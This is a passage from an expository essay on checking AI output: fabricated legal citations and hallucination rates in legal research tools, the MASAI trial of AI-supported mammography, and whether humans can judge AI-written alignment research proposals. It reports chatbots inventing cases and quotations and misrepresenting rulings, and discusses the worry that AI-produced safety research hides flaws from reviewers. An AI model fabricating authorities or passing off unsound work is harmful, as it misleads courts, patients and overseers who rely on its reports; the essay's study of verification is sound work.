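**Does the case exist?** The citation for *Tseng* points to page 155 of volume 525 of the US Supreme Court's reports. Anyone can type it into the free lookup on CourtListener, a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, and see that *Tseng* comes up. The citation that ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* brings up a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*, so a reader can see at once that *Varghese* was invented. Unpublished decisions are harder to check, because a real one may be missing from the database.

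**Is the quotation exact?** Someone has to open the judgment and search for the words. The quotation attributed to *Tseng* fails this check, because Castel found that the case does not contain it. A computer can compare the words if it has the full text, but a quotation that matches exactly can still mislead. Castel mentions a lawyer who changed the meaning of a court's ruling by replacing parts of it with ellipses.

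**Does the case support the proposition?** In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations did not exist, then deleted the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

A lawyer has to read *Tseng* to answer this question about it. The Supreme Court decided the case a few months before countries signed the Montreal Convention, so the decision interprets an older treaty, the Warsaw Convention. The Court described that treaty's main purpose as giving international air travel uniform rules. A lawyer could argue that the newer treaty has the same purpose, but that argument would probably have hurt Mata, because if the time limit is supposed to be the same in every country, American bankruptcy law should not be able to pause it. So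 including even an accurate account of *Tseng* might have been a mistake, and his lawyers could not have learned that from a database.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that even a real case may come from the wrong jurisdiction, or from a court whose rulings don't bind the court hearing the current case, or may have arisen at a different stage of a lawsuit.

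To check whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and flags any that overruled or weakened it. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, though Free Law Project is building a free one. No later decision has overruled *Tseng*, but the Montreal Convention has replaced the Warsaw Convention on most international routes, so a lawyer still has to judge how far the reasoning in *Tseng* applies under the newer treaty.

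| Question | Check | Skill needed | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Free lookup | Care in comparing names | 1 minute |
| Is the quotation exact? | Search the judgment | Careful reading | 2 minutes |
| Does it support the point? | Read the judgment | Legal training | 15 minutes to several hours |
| Is it still good law? | Citator, then any flagged cases | A subscription, and legal training if there is a flag | 3 minutes or more |

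The times are assumptions, but the order is hard to dispute, because the first check takes care but no legal training, while two good lawyers might disagree about the third.

People got all four wrong before chatbots existed. Castel cites a 1993 decision that reprimanded a lawyer for relying on a single case without disclosing that a higher court had set it aside.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

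Many legal AI tools use retrieval, meaning they search a collection of documents and then have a model write an answer from what they find. The best-known test of such tools, now mostly of historical interest, is a preregistered study by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford. They tested commercial research tools, some marketed as free of hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) recounts that the tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

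Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four models. The 317 questions covered the EU's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. The lowest figure came from a system using GPT-5, but changing only the search method can make a large difference. On data protection law, GPT-5's rate was 20% with one method and 36% with the other.

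Longer answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. The better of those two systems made about 18 separate claims per answer on data protection law, and only 1.5% of them lacked support. If errors were independent, about 24% of such answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.985¹⁸), close to the 20% that Das and colleagues found. Even when 98.5% of a tool's claims are supported, then, a lawyer should expect to correct about one answer in five.

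Das and colleagues also count the answers with a claim that the sources contradict. This stricter count is sometimes higher than the broader count, which should include it, so the broader one is safer to rely on. None of the eight systems is a commercial product, and their models are no longer the best available.

Invented cases are a narrower problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the rest of the citation. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The rise after 2024 doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in 2026,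 because Liu and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.1.

Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

Errors on the third and fourth questions are harder to count. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis often cite real cases for principles those cases do not contain. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Changes in legislation cause similar errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law, including a statute that parliament had amended in 2018, and the rate of confident but wrong answers reached 31.7%.

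### Can a second model check the first?

Schwartz asked the model that had invented *Varghese* whether it was real. Asking a different model is only slightly better if that model also relies on its training alone. ChatGPT had given the case plausible parties, a docket number and the names of real judges, and a second model trained on similar text is likely to rate the same details as plausible. Magnus saw this weakness in sampling several chatbots. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 reports on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems. A minority had checked the advice by comparing several models, and most mentioned no check.

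A database lookup can also fail, but for reasons unrelated to the AI's errors. The database may lack an old or unpublished decision, but it won't return a match for a fake one just because the name sounds right. Everyone who runs the lookup also gets the same result, so the opposing lawyer and the judge can repeat the check.

Liu and colleagues measured how much searching a legal database helps a model find citation errors. They took excerpts from real briefs written before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, then added 300 model-written descriptions of rulings, most of them wrong. Of the 4,499 citations in the full set, 1,107 contained an error. With access to the database, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, which was 26.2% better than without searching. It needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

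GPT-5 reliably caught citations to cases that did not exist and names that did not match. It also caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the original page numbering. A firm using this checker would know to have a person check the page numbers.

A checker that flagged every citation would catch every error, so false alarms matter too. Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 55.0% for GPT-5. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, and this score implies that only about 41% of the flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. In a typical brief, a far smaller share would be wrong, so even more of the flags would be false alarms. The checker can still be worth running, since it also found real mistakes in briefs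 that lawyers filed before chatbots existed.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal that a model may generate legal arguments by any method, as long as a fixed procedure checks each one and blocks any that fail, much as Lean does with proofs. This would work well for the first of the four questions and fairly well for the second. For the third, somebody would first have to translate the judgment and the argument into a formal language. The specification gap would then move to the translation, because the hard part in *Tseng* is deciding what the judgment implies about a different treaty.

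### Does checking cancel the time saved?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that AI will often have negligible net value for lawyers, because models have no contact with reality and nobody can see how they reach an answer, while lawyers owe the court strict duties of honesty. Any gain in speed therefore brings a greater need to check the output by hand. According to eDiscovery Today's summary of the argument, also titled *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), the time, skill and ethical attention needed to check a text limit serious legal work, however fast AI can write it. Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), so it is worth testing with numbers.

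Suppose an AI drafts a brief that cites 20 cases, and five of them turn out to be useless. Each replacement takes half an hour to find, read and check. The hours below are invented, but based on the rough times given earlier.

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cases | 4 | 0 |
| Instruct the model | 0 | 0.5 |
| Look up cases and compare quotations | 0 | 1 |
| Read the cases | 5 | 5 |
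| Run the citator | 1 | 1 |
| Write or edit the brief | 5 | 2 |
| Replace five bad citations | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **12** |

The lawyer saves three hours even after checking everything. Reading the cases is the most time-consuming part of verification, but a careful lawyer would have read them anyway. The lawyer stops saving time only when 11 of the 20 citations are bad.

Another lawyer might have relied on published summaries, spending one hour on them instead of five on the judgments. The old total was then 11 hours, so using AI and checking it properly takes an hour longer. The paradox holds for this lawyer, but the extra time goes on work the lawyer should already have been doing.

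This is close to the reply in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), published in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. It argues that verification has always been the lawyer's job, that editing a draft is faster than writing one, and that many litigators were already citing cases they had not read. It also objects that Yuvaraj offers no measurements of how long checking takes, though it offers none for its own claim about editing.

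A reader of the magazine with more than 30 years in practice replied that ordinary research does not produce nonexistent cases, and that proving a case doesn't exist can take a long time. The second claim seems overstated for published cases, because looking up the citation usually shows a different case on that page. The reader's point about what the model leaves out is stronger.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains why omissions are different. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation because it is on the page, but nothing on the page points to an important case that the model missed. The only way to find it is to redo the research. In the example, this adds back the four hours of searching. The search would also find the five replacements, which saves one hour, so the total is 15 hours and the benefit is gone. Yuvaraj is therefore right about work in which a missed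 case would be disastrous and only a full search would reveal it. A lawyer who already knows the main cases in the field doesn't need that search and can keep most of the saving.

### What courts and professional bodies require

Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations before chatbots arrived. Castel relied on Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal positions are based on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. He added that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool.

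Newer rules make the duty more explicit. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, and less is needed when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026, includes a model rule that judges can adopt. Under that rule, whoever signs a filing must carefully review any AI-assisted text and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. The rule also covers people without a lawyer, who are the least likely to have a paid citator.

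One US state's amended court rules also require people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). California's State Bar has proposed a similar duty for lawyers. Using a specialist product does not excuse anyone from checking. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

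Williams objects that these rules direct lawyers to match their checking to the tool's weaknesses, which hardly anyone has measured for ordinary legal tasks. The law firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had told its lawyers in writing to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed invented material. The policy did not specify how much checking that tool and task needed. Williams notes that when full checking would take too long, a lawyer can decline the work, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts that are easy to check, or accept some risk and sign. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for all of it, however it was prepared.

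## Breast cancer screening

When a radiologist marks a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as clear, there is usually no practical way to confirm the result that day, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation before filing it. If the radiologist missed a cancer, the woman may find out only when she notices a lump a year later.

Doctors discover false alarms much sooner than missed cancers. A radiologist who sees something suspicious recalls the woman for more tests, and a tissue sample can show whether she has cancer.

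Nobody can promptly check whether each all-clear result is correct, so hospitals have to rely on how a screening method performs across many women. The best evidence about AI comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported screening with the usual European practice of having two radiologists read every scan.

### How the trial worked

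Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. A radiographer took the images, and the hospital's computer system then assigned the woman at random to the AI group or the comparison group. Neither she nor the radiographer knew which.
2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
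3. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
4. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the images without the marks first, and then with them.
5. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.
6. Over the following two years, the researchers counted the cancers that screening had not found.

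The program never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. The radiologists knew which group they were reading for, which they chose by rolling a die before each session.

The random assignment matters because nobody knew how many cancers there were to find. With more than 50,000 women in each group, the two groups probably had similar numbers of cancers, so a large difference in the results would be due to the method of reading.

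Lång and colleagues reported interim results for the first 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the 92% of examinations that needed only one reader. The researchers did not measure how much time this saved.

The scores also helped radiologists focus on the right scans. About 7% of the examinations got a score of 10, and these contained 208 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group. The 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 contained six of these cancers.

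### Calculating sensitivity when the truth arrives late

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening finds. Nobody can calculate it on the day of screening, because nobody knows yet how many cancers the radiologists missed. The researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due.

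*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for about 106,000 women. The cancer counts below are calculated from its published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
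| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% | 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% |

The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.031). The false alarm rate was the same in both groups, with radiologists recalling 1.5% of the women without cancer.

Two radiologists reading the same scans normally miss more than a quarter of cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that two readers found 73.9% of cancers in Danish scans, while the first reader alone found 63.7%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that double reading in Germany found about 70% to 72%.

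However, sensitivity can rise without much benefit to patients. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338 ÷ 431). Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two years, so finding them early could help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

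The interim results gave some reason for concern about overdiagnosis. Radiologists found 60 in situ cancers in the AI group and 38 in the comparison group. These cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. But an expert panel concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the extra cancers in the trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Later screening rounds will provide better evidence. If AI mainly helps radiologists find cancers earlier, they should find fewer at the next round.

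### What a non-inferiority test shows

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to more interval cancers. There were 12% fewer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). But if the true rates were the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41), so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

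The MASAI trial was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the results rule out a new method being worse than the existing one by more than a limit set in advance. The researchers set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 extra per 100,000 women, weighing the risk against the reduced workload.

Gommers and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two interval cancer rates at 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

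A non-inferiority test is stricter than failing to find a difference. If a trial a quarter of the size had found the same ratio of 0.88, its confidence interval would have run from about 0.49 to 1.6. The researchers could have reported "no significant difference", but they could not have ruled out 50% more interval cancers with AI, and AI would have failed the non-inferiority test.

The 20% limit is still a judgment. Someone who thinks 10% more interval cancers would be too many can accept every number in the trial and conclude that the trial was too small.

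### Does the trial show that a particular scan was read correctly?

In the group screened with AI, screening or follow-up found cancer in about 7.9 of every 1,000 women. Among those with a clear result, about 1.6 in 1,000 were later diagnosed with an interval cancer. A clear result therefore lowers a woman's risk to about a fifth of what it was before screening, but it cannot identify which women still have cancer.

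An interval cancer does not prove that a radiologist misread the scan. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Dense tissue may have hidden other tumours, or they may have grown after the scan. "The scan was read correctly" can mean that the woman had no cancer or that the images showed no sign of one, but follow-up directly tests only whether she had cancer.

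### Other hospitals, machines and software versions

All the radiologists in the trial worked at one centre, most had years of experience, and they used one type of X-ray machine and one version of the AI program. Results could differ elsewhere.

Transpara's developers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. At the trial's Swedish sites, 21% got a score of 1 and 7% got a score of 10. A hospital that planned its staffing around the expected figure would have misjudged how many examinations needed a second reader.

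Studies in other countries are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans in Denmark, up from 7.0. In a German study of 463,094 women, they found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. But women in these studies were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain. These figures also count only cancers found at screening.

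The studies also tested different ways of using AI. In one Swedish study, AI replaced one of two radiologists, while in a Korean one it assisted a radiologist who would otherwise have worked alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines these two with MASAI and reports that screening with AI found 13% more cancers, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The reviewers advise against using this average because the three studies addressed different questions.

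A newer version of the software may not perform like the old one either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in MASAI, with version 2.1 on scans from Norway. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the newer version did so in 44.5% of cases and the older one in 45.0%. So the update improved scores mainly for cancers radiologists were already finding. The radiologists had read these scans without the new scores, so it is unclear how they would have responded to them.

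### Do radiologists keep their skill?

Comparing MASAI's two groups could not show whether using AI makes radiologists worse at reading scans without it, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. If AI use had this effect, the comparison group's results would also have suffered, and AI would have looked better than it was.

The researchers also wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, and expected a high score to make them more alert and a low one to make them less likely to raise false alarms. This is dangerous when the program wrongly gives a cancer a low score, because only one radiologist then reads the scan and expects to find nothing. The false alarm rate did not rise during the trial, which Lång and colleagues take as a sign that the scores did not harm the radiologists' judgment. But they warn that people may come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown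 it is safe.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors to spot abnormalities comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. In colonoscopy, there is also evidence that doctors may lose skill after AI is introduced. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, and reading mammograms is a different skill. Hospitals could test for the same effect by having radiologists read some scans without AI each month, including some with known cancers.

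### Monitoring after deployment

A method that worked in 2022 may work less well later. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways this happens. A hospital may change how it collects data, richer people may move into the area and change its mix of patients, or news of a celebrity's illness may bring in people who would not otherwise have come. The AI then receives cases unlike those in its training data, a problem called dataset shift.

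Monitoring means watching for signs of such changes, and some appear much sooner than others:

| What a hospital can measure | When it is known | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the program cannot process, and the spread of risk scores | The same day | A new machine or image format |
| Share of women recalled | Once radiologists have read the scans | Radiologists have become more or less cautious |
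| Cancers found per 1,000 women | After further tests | Detection has changed, or the women have |
| Interval cancers | Up to two years later | Screening is missing more or fewer cancers |

The MASAI trial used several safeguards. In the interim results, the program failed to process 0.8% of scans, which radiologists read in the usual way. The researchers watched for a fall in the recall rate, which could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. They could also have stopped the trial if detection had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

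Interval cancers are the most direct measure of missed cancers, but a single hospital has too few of them to detect a rise quickly. One that screens 10,000 women a year should expect about 16 at MASAI's rate, and chance alone could easily produce any number from 8 to 23. If the true rate rose by half, the hospital would still see 23 or fewer about half the time. Hospitals would notice such a rise sooner if they pooled their results.

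Updates are a further difficulty. If a company changed its program every month, it would have released 24 new versions before anyone had two years of follow-up on the original. Lång and colleagues therefore planned to store the trial's mammograms so researchers could test new versions on scans whose outcomes are already known. This could quickly show whether an update gives low scores to known cancers. It would not reveal a problem with a new X-ray machine, because the stored images all came from the old one.

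An update that improves the program can still make results worse for a while, because radiologists learn from experience when to trust the scores, and what they have learned may not hold for the new version. Hatherley cites an experiment in which people working with AI became much less accurate after an update and recovered only as they got used to the new version.

### Can a good record justify belief without insight?

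Transpara uses deep learning, so nobody can trace in detail why it gives a particular scan a score of 10. Some philosophers think that doctors therefore have no good reason to believe such scores. Others think that a good track record is reason enough.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defended relying on computer simulations that have a good record, a view they called computational reliabilism. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) applied it to medicine. The theory extends reliabilism to computer systems, so a person can be justified in believing a reliable system's output even if nobody can follow how the system works. People need evidence that the system is reliable, but this can come from outside the system, such as from tests against known cases, attempts to make it fail, its past successes and failures, and experts' knowledge of the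 field.

High accuracy alone does not justify believing a program's outputs. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a program that two researchers trained to sort photos of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with about 95% accuracy. Durán argues that nobody should believe its outputs, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the program ignores. There is more reason to believe a program that looks for tumours, because tumours are visible in many mammograms and a tissue sample can confirm them.

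The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a system can almost always be right and still make a mistake so bad that people should stop calling it reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) replies that whether they should depends on the cause of the mistake. If the mistake does not recur when someone runs the system again, it was bad luck. If it recurs, people should find out why, and may suspend their trust only in the conditions that cause it. For example, a face recognition system that fails on people in masks may still be reliable for everyone else.

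In screening, measuring how serious the errors are is more useful than rerunning the system. A program that always gives the same image the same score will repeat every mistake, so a rerun would count them all as systematic. Gommers and colleagues measured severity and found 38 interval cancers larger than 2 cm in the AI group and 48 in the comparison group. They did not test whether this difference was due to chance, but there is no sign in these numbers that AI replaced many small errors with a few very serious ones.

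In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) imagine a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is very reliable, but if it malfunctioned, the doctor would have no way to notice. They argue that, from the doctor's point of view, the prediction could easily be false, so even when it is correct, the doctor is right by luck and does not know that it is correct.

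This is a version of the safety condition on knowledge, but it also requires that the doctor can tell the belief is safe. A reliabilist would reject the added requirement, since by that standard few doctors know anything from a blood test whose chemistry they cannot check. The objection is also weaker for MASAI than for the imagined case, because the radiologist reads the same images as the program before seeing its marks. This gives some protection against a malfunction, though less when the scan has a low score and only one radiologist reads it.

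Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think that Durán and Formanek applied it to the wrong thing. They argue that a belief comes from a person using a computer, so the two must be reliable together. For example, an experienced operator will be more cautious than a beginner when a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". They add that the required reliability rises with the harm an error could do, and that most people have to depend on independent certifiers to judge whether a system meets it.

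MASAI fits this revised theory well because it tested radiologists and software together. For the same reason, its results are weaker evidence about a clinic whose radiologists have little experience.

When a doctor and a program disagree, a reliabilist might advise believing whichever is more reliable. Hatherley replies that it is often unclear which that is, because the answer can differ between the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular condition. This is the reference-class problem again. In the interim results, for example, the program flagged 490 examinations as extremely high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. They overruled the program on the other 301, and only the follow-up could show how often they were right to, through a count of later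 cancers among those women. The overall sensitivity of 80.5% does not help answer that question.

Alvarado (2024) argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that people cannot judge a system's reliability without considering its internal features. For example, a well-known image classifier seemed able to tell huskies from wolves but relied partly on snow in the background. Its record would have been good as long as the wolves were in snow and the huskies were not. Someone who knew about the snow could have predicted when the classifier would fail, which would have been impossible from its record alone.

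This seems to be the best of the objections. Insight into the system would help people predict whether the Swedish results will hold with a new machine or in another country. Without it, hospitals have to run more local tests. The objection does not show that those results are unreliable, because they are measurements of what happened. Schmidt and Blatt accept part of the point, and would require developers to give certifiers a description of the system's main parts and known problems.

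Even a justified belief may not be enough reason to act. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Durán and Jongsma think that doctors should not blindly follow a reliable system's recommendations. A patient may have good reasons to refuse a treatment that the system correctly predicts would work.

### What would a sceptic and a supporter of the trial disagree about?

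The trial's claim is about the rate of interval cancers in a large group. A sceptic and a supporter of the trial can therefore both accept that rate and still agree that nobody can confirm today that a particular clear result is right.

They can also agree that a woman who finds a lump six months after a clear result should see a doctor, because about 1.6 in 1,000 clear results are followed by an interval cancer.

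They would disagree if the sceptic concluded that hospitals should reject AI because nobody can confirm its clear results. Women whose scans were read by two radiologists could not confirm theirs either, and slightly more of them later had an interval cancer than women whose scans were read with AI. A sceptic who would accept the two radiologists needs a different reason to reject AI. The reason could be that a limit of 20% more interval cancers is too generous, or that the scores will make radiologists careless after a few years.

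They might also disagree about whether a hospital in another country should adopt the Swedish method. The supporter may think the trial is enough evidence, while the sceptic points out that the hospital has different machines and less experienced radiologists. The hospital can check by running the program on its own old scans, where it already knows which women developed cancer, and then having its radiologists try the method on a small scale.

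## Research proposals and research findings

Even an experienced research funder gets much less feedback than a hospital does. A hospital finds out within a few years roughly how many cancers its radiologists missed. A funder who turns down a research plan usually never learns whether it would have worked, because nobody carries it out. If the funder accepts a plan and it leads to nothing, the plan may have been bad, or it may have been a reasonable risk that failed.

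The two-year research plan is the sceptic's best example, because it has no certificate and competent people disagree about what makes a plan good. Much of the argument about judging research concerns alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, because some researchers hope to hand a lot of that work to AI.

### Is research easier to judge than to produce?

Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that evaluating something is easier than generating it in a great many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between smartphones they could never build. There are exceptions; for example, encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. But Leike claimed that academic research and alignment research both follow the rule.

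In support of this, he argued that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, people with good ideas could not convince anyone else, and everyone would have to reach the same ideas separately. This shows that researchers can eventually recognise good work, but they often do so after years of further experiments, and a funder has to decide before those experiments begin.

John Wentworth disagrees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. One of his examples is a desk and screen that hold the neck at a slightly awkward angle, causing soreness hours later that takes some effort to explain. Buyers don't check for such flaws, so companies have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects alignment research done by AI systems to have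 similar unnoticed flaws, because people will check the properties they know to look for and miss others that matter.

He also gives the example of a hypothetical published paper claiming that a certain protein controls inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or badly invented data, but one paper does not contain enough information to show whether its result is right.

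Wentworth presents all this as a disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy. Others in the field reject this account and say Christiano claims only that checking is easier than producing, which could be true even if both were very hard. For example, a person who cannot spot every fault in a chair may still do better to buy one than to build one. One of those who reject Wentworth's account adds that Christiano considers hiring difficult because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

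The comparative claim seems right for most research, but a funder can't tell from it whether the checking will be good enough. Suppose a plan takes 300 hours to write and 60 to judge well, which makes judging five times easier. If the funder receives 40 plans and has one specialist with 400 hours available, each plan gets 10 hours, and the specialist will miss some of the flaws that a full review would find. Leike's claim about the ratio could therefore be true even if Wentworth is right about what happens to the funder.

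Wentworth's household examples also suggest that hidden faults do not make delegation pointless, since people live comfortably with imperfect chairs and keyboards. Such faults are more serious when one overlooked property could be disastrous, as in a plan for controlling a powerful AI system. Wentworth still gives some real probability to AI doing most alignment work successfully, though he does not expect it.

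### Numbers, experiments and arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that the answer depends on the kind of research, and separates three:

- Some research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, and anyone can see whether the number went up.
- Ordinary experimental science takes more judgment. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a theory's predictions came true.
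- Conceptual research offers arguments or ways of thinking that do not yet make testable predictions, so people can only think about whether they are convincing.

Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of settling questions in philosophy or politics by argument alone. But conceptual research can lead to claims that can be tested. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, and astronomers could then test it against the orbit of Mercury. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science, with the advantage that researchers can run experiments quickly and look inside the system they are studying. The conceptual part includes the overall case that a new system is safe to release, which would be risky to test by releasing the system.

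He also points out that people rarely judge an output without considering who produced it. A detailed and consistent alibi is good evidence from an ordinary suspect, since few people could invent one, but it would be very weak evidence from a suspect who could invent any story at will.

Magnus's point that a chatbot's expert style is poor evidence of knowledge seems to hold for research plans too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what people in the same fields published in 2026. Experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. This is much the pattern Wentworth would predict, because a reviewer in a hurry will notice presentation first. The proposals whose ideas no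 human paper shared did worst, which makes it less likely that the models had found good directions people had neglected. However, "expected success" is the experts' guess, and some of those guesses will be wrong.

### Do experts agree about proposals?

If two specialists read the same plans, how often do they prefer the same one? Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had to answer this before they could test whether AI models judge safety research well. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. The procedure was:

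1. Four researchers separately scored the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5, and stated how confident they were.
2. They split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

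Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The researchers did hardly any better until Baig and colleagues began to discard the less certain judgments:

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart (the final benchmark) | 77% |

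The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and the proposals in some pairs answer different questions. Its 77% figure is a fair estimate of how often researchers agree when one of them is sure and sees a large difference. It doesn't measure agreement on typical pairs, which make up most of the decisions that funders find difficult. The sceptic can cite the 53% figure for those.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would resolve many of these disagreements. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment might settle, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Experiments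 cannot settle these differences, so a funder may have to choose.

The models did worse than the people. Claude Fable 5 scored best, matching the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

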